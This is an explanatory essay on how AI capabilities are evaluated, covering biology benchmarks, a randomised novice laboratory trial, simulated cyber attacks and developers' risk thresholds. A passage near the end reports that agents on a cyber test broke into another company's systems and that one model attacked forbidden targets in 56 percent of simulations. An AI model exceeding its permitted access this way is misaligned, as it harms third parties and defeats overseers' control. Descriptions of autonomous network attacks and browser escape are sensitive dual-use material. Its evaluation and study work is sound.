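Other parts of the job change from year to year. Last year, the bookkeeper might have moved the accounts to new software, learned the tax rules for selling abroad, and worked out why a payment had gone missing. The firm can't predict what will come up next year, but it can test how the system handles unfamiliar work. It could invent a tax rule and write a manual for imaginary accounting software, so that neither is covered in the training data. Some requests should be as vague as the ones a busy manager sends. The firm would then measure how well the system does after reading the instructions, and how quickly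 it improves with correction. A few human bookkeepers should do the same exercise for comparison.

Ability scores are worth adding if they help predict these results. A tester could rate the demands of each of last year's unfamiliar duties, as described in the previous section, and use the system's ability profile to predict which ones it would fail. If these predictions are no better than those based on the system's record on invoices, the firm can ignore the profile. The firm should also have the system close the accounts for a whole month, because it might handle each step on its own but lose track of how the steps fit together.

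Suppose the system passes the invoice test but learns new rules slowly. The firm could let it enter invoices and leave everything else to the bookkeeper. But then someone or something has to notice when an invoice isn't routine, such as the first one in a foreign currency. The test should include some invoices the system isn't equipped to process, and mark its response to these correct only if it sends them to the bookkeeper.

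## Testing for dangerous capabilities

A firm can test whether a system handles invoices by giving it some, but nobody can safely run a fully realistic test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the test would involve making the weapon. Testers instead measure something related and infer from it whether the model could help, so their conclusions depend heavily on what they chose to measure.

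Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model would help children who can't add. She could ask the model how carrying works. She could tell it that a pupil added 47 and 38 and got 75, and ask what went wrong. Or she could let one class use the model and compare that class's sums with those of a class without it. The first two tests mostly measure what the model knows, and only the last shows what children can do with it. Testing in biology has moved through roughly these stages since 2024.

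### Questions about hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Questions about the most dangerous facts could have taught attackers something, so the researchers asked about related material and removed anything sensitive. They assumed that a model that doesn't know the related material probably doesn't know the dangerous details either.

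A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, though a low score is reassuring only if the tester has tried hard to elicit answers. Even a model with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into a working series of steps.

Li and colleagues also wanted a way to test "unlearning", which is training that removes knowledge from a model. Their unlearning method greatly reduced WMDP scores but mostly preserved MMLU scores, and they could not recover the missing knowledge with probes or adversarial prompts.

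WMDP is now mainly of historical interest. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) thought WMDP's questions often resembled a science quiz, and found that leading models already scored close to the maximum.

### Questions about laboratory problems

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025, is much harder. According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed it, the test has 322 questions on practical virology and focuses on working out why an experiment has gone wrong. Many questions include images, and some draw on tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

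Models passed that mark quickly. Notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, list VCT scores of 40 to 57 percent for the models compared, with Mythos Preview scoring highest (*Section 2* of the notes).

Diagnosing a failed experiment is part of a virologist's job, so the VCT comes closer to measuring a skill than WMDP does. But the model only has to answer a question an expert has already written. A virologist at work has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter, and carry out the fix. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) accordingly describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the capability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Beam's developers also left out the questions with images, so its score can't be compared with scores on the full test.

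Knowledge questions also miss much of what current models do. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives separate results for agentic tasks, such as reproducing published biological AI tools. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on these and set records on three of the four knowledge benchmarks. The agentic tasks test whether a model can do the work itself, but only the part done on a computer.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

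The best public evidence about physical work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and set them five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

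Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with them. The second group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including the VCT. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

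The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

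Other results hinted at a benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps come in sequence and anyone who reaches a late one has usually passed the earlier ones.

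After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent. For the three core tasks together, the estimated multiplier was 1.32. Because they chose this analysis after the fact, it's weaker evidence than the registered comparison, but it uses far more of the data.

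### What the laboratory result can and can't show

The trial shows that a high score on written questions doesn't guarantee a large benefit to novices, but it doesn't rule out a benefit. Two more completions in the group with models would have put that group ahead. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

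It's also hard to say where the benefit was lost. Some of the knowledge may never have reached the participants. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. In the medical study described earlier, members of the public similarly did poorly with models that did well alone. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis. But heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

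The models caused some of the loss. On one task, they often gave participants incorrect technical details, and participants with models requested the right materials no more often than those without. A good VCT score evidently did not guarantee reliable knowledge of that task.

Manual skill is another possible bottleneck. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone work conveys things that text can't. But the group without models did much better than the researchers had expected at growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. Manual skill may therefore be a smaller obstacle than sceptics think, at least for some tasks.

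The models used in the trial are now old. Participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Current models might give better advice, and people have had more practice using them. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

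Hong and colleagues paid people to attempt the tasks. A trial of this design can measure how often attempts succeed but not whether models make people more likely to try, which also affects the risk. If a model raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4 and doubled the number of people who tried, the expected number of successes would be 2.8 times as high.

### Simulated attacks from start to finish

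Cyber security is easier to test, because a simulated network can run the same kinds of software as a real one and a model can do the whole job itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports both narrow tests and complete attacks. The narrow tests are "capture the flag" problems, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to reach hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level problems. No model had solved a problem at that level before April 2025.

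These problems test skills in isolation, but an attack requires many steps in a row. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

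A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment that no model had previously finished, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems.

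Tests of narrow skills and simulations of complete attacks can produce different estimates of the same model's capability. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the longer simulations. It was four months behind the leading closed models on the narrow tasks and seven months behind on the simulations.

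The simulations leave out much of what protects a real network. They have no active defenders and little defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. At a success rate of 30 percent, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97 percent of the time if nothing stopped the attacker from trying again. A defender who noticed the first failure might prevent the other nine attempts. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

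The April results may also understate what the model can do, because its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on how much text it could process.

### How developers word their thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published capability levels at which they must add safeguards. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company must protect a model better if it can do certain things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that its thresholds describe what a system might help someone do or might do on its own. The wording of a threshold determines whether a tester has to show that the system could help a person or that it could act alone.

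The wording below of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2) follows two secondary accounts, *CB Threat Models* and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What the wording describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Help given to a person |
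| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process itself through connected equipment | Help given to a person, or the model's own performance |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets | The model's own performance |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | The model's own performance |
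| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | Help given to a person |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of new weapons | The model's expertise, compared with a person's |

None of these thresholds is worded in terms of knowledge. Testing for OpenAI's lower biology threshold requires something like the trial by Hong and colleagues, which compared people using a model with people using ordinary tools. Testing for its cyber thresholds requires something like the simulated attacks, but against better-protected targets.

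Anthropic (2026) says it revised the wording of the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the threat it was concerned about. According to ConductAtlas, the earlier wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. But the two versions need different evidence, because a model could save a team months of work without being able to replace its best scientist. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, though less clearly than earlier models had. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have been enough to cross the threshold under the earlier wording.

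OpenAI's wording may change too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the company's plans in August, but OpenAI still used the 2025 cyber threshold when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in September.

### The evidence developers accepted in 2026

In biology, Anthropic relied mostly on written evidence. Its February 2026 system card lists long virology tasks, virology questions with images, experts' attempts to misuse the model, trials in which people used it to prepare virology protocols, and tests run with a US government centre. *CB Threat Models* reports that the company considered CB-1 "likely crossed" for Mythos Preview, noting that the model gave specific information that saved even experts substantial time.

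The trial of Mythos Preview shows that help from a model can raise scores considerably without producing success. *Section 2* reports average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of the model. But people assisted by Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. If a critical error is one that would make the work fail, the typical plan wouldn't have worked.

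For some later models, Anthropic also argued by comparing them with other models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Because Claude Sonnet 5 scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test, Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The company judged Sonnet 5's chemical and biological risk separately. This kind of inference from general ability works only if the tests cover whatever makes a model dangerous. A model that is weaker overall could still be better at an important skill that nobody tested.

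On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level.

The evidence for the second announcement came largely from Astra's attacks on real software. Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

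This evidence is much closer to the wording of the threshold than Anthropic's evidence in biology, but OpenAI's conclusion still requires some inference. The first condition requires success against "many" critical systems without human intervention, and the published examples cover only a few. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real systems, found that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest ones. These failures suggest that Astra's success depends heavily on the target, though they don't refute OpenAI's conclusion, since the threshold doesn't require a model to break every system.

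OpenAI also tested what Astra would do without being asked. In the Hugging Face incident, agents taking a cyber test had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI later built simulations that gave models a similar opportunity. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. Although Astra was the more capable attacker, it was less inclined to attack without permission in these tests. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

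### Acting on knowledge tests as a precaution

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic training make weapons. Ho and Berg considered the decision largely justified, even though they thought existing tests gave no strong evidence that amateurs could succeed with a model's help.

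One argument for such caution is that releasing a dangerous model could contribute to a catastrophe, while restricting a harmless one inconveniences its users. Knowledge tests are also quick enough for a developer to run before every release, whereas the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory and its results appeared about six months later. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* adds that few people have had access to the practical knowledge tested by the VCT, and that this scarcity has been a form of protection.

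Sceptics argue that the tests overstate the risk because a weapon also requires things other than answers, such as manual skill, equipment, materials and repeated trials in the real world. Ho and Berg take these objections seriously but don't consider them decisive, because some people already have access to laboratories and virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as a much greater obstacle than the other obstacles. The laboratory trial supports the sceptics on the size of the effect in mid-2025. An increase of more than 2.6-fold on a typical task is unlikely, according to its pooled estimate, though this applies only to the models tested and to novices like the participants.

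Knowledge tests also become less useful as models improve. Suppose five models in 100 could substantially help an attacker, and all five pass a knowledge test, along with 60 of the other 95. A model that fails is then safe to release as far as this risk is concerned, while one that passes has about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous, up from 5 percent before the test. Once all 100 pass, the test provides no information, and a developer that restricts every model that passes would restrict all of them.

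That could still be the right policy, but it has drawbacks. The same biology helps people develop vaccines, and Li and colleagues warn that removing a model's knowledge of cybersecurity may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving most users a model without the hazardous knowledge and approved researchers the full version. OpenAI has taken a similar approach with Astra by limiting its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. The company acknowledges that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.
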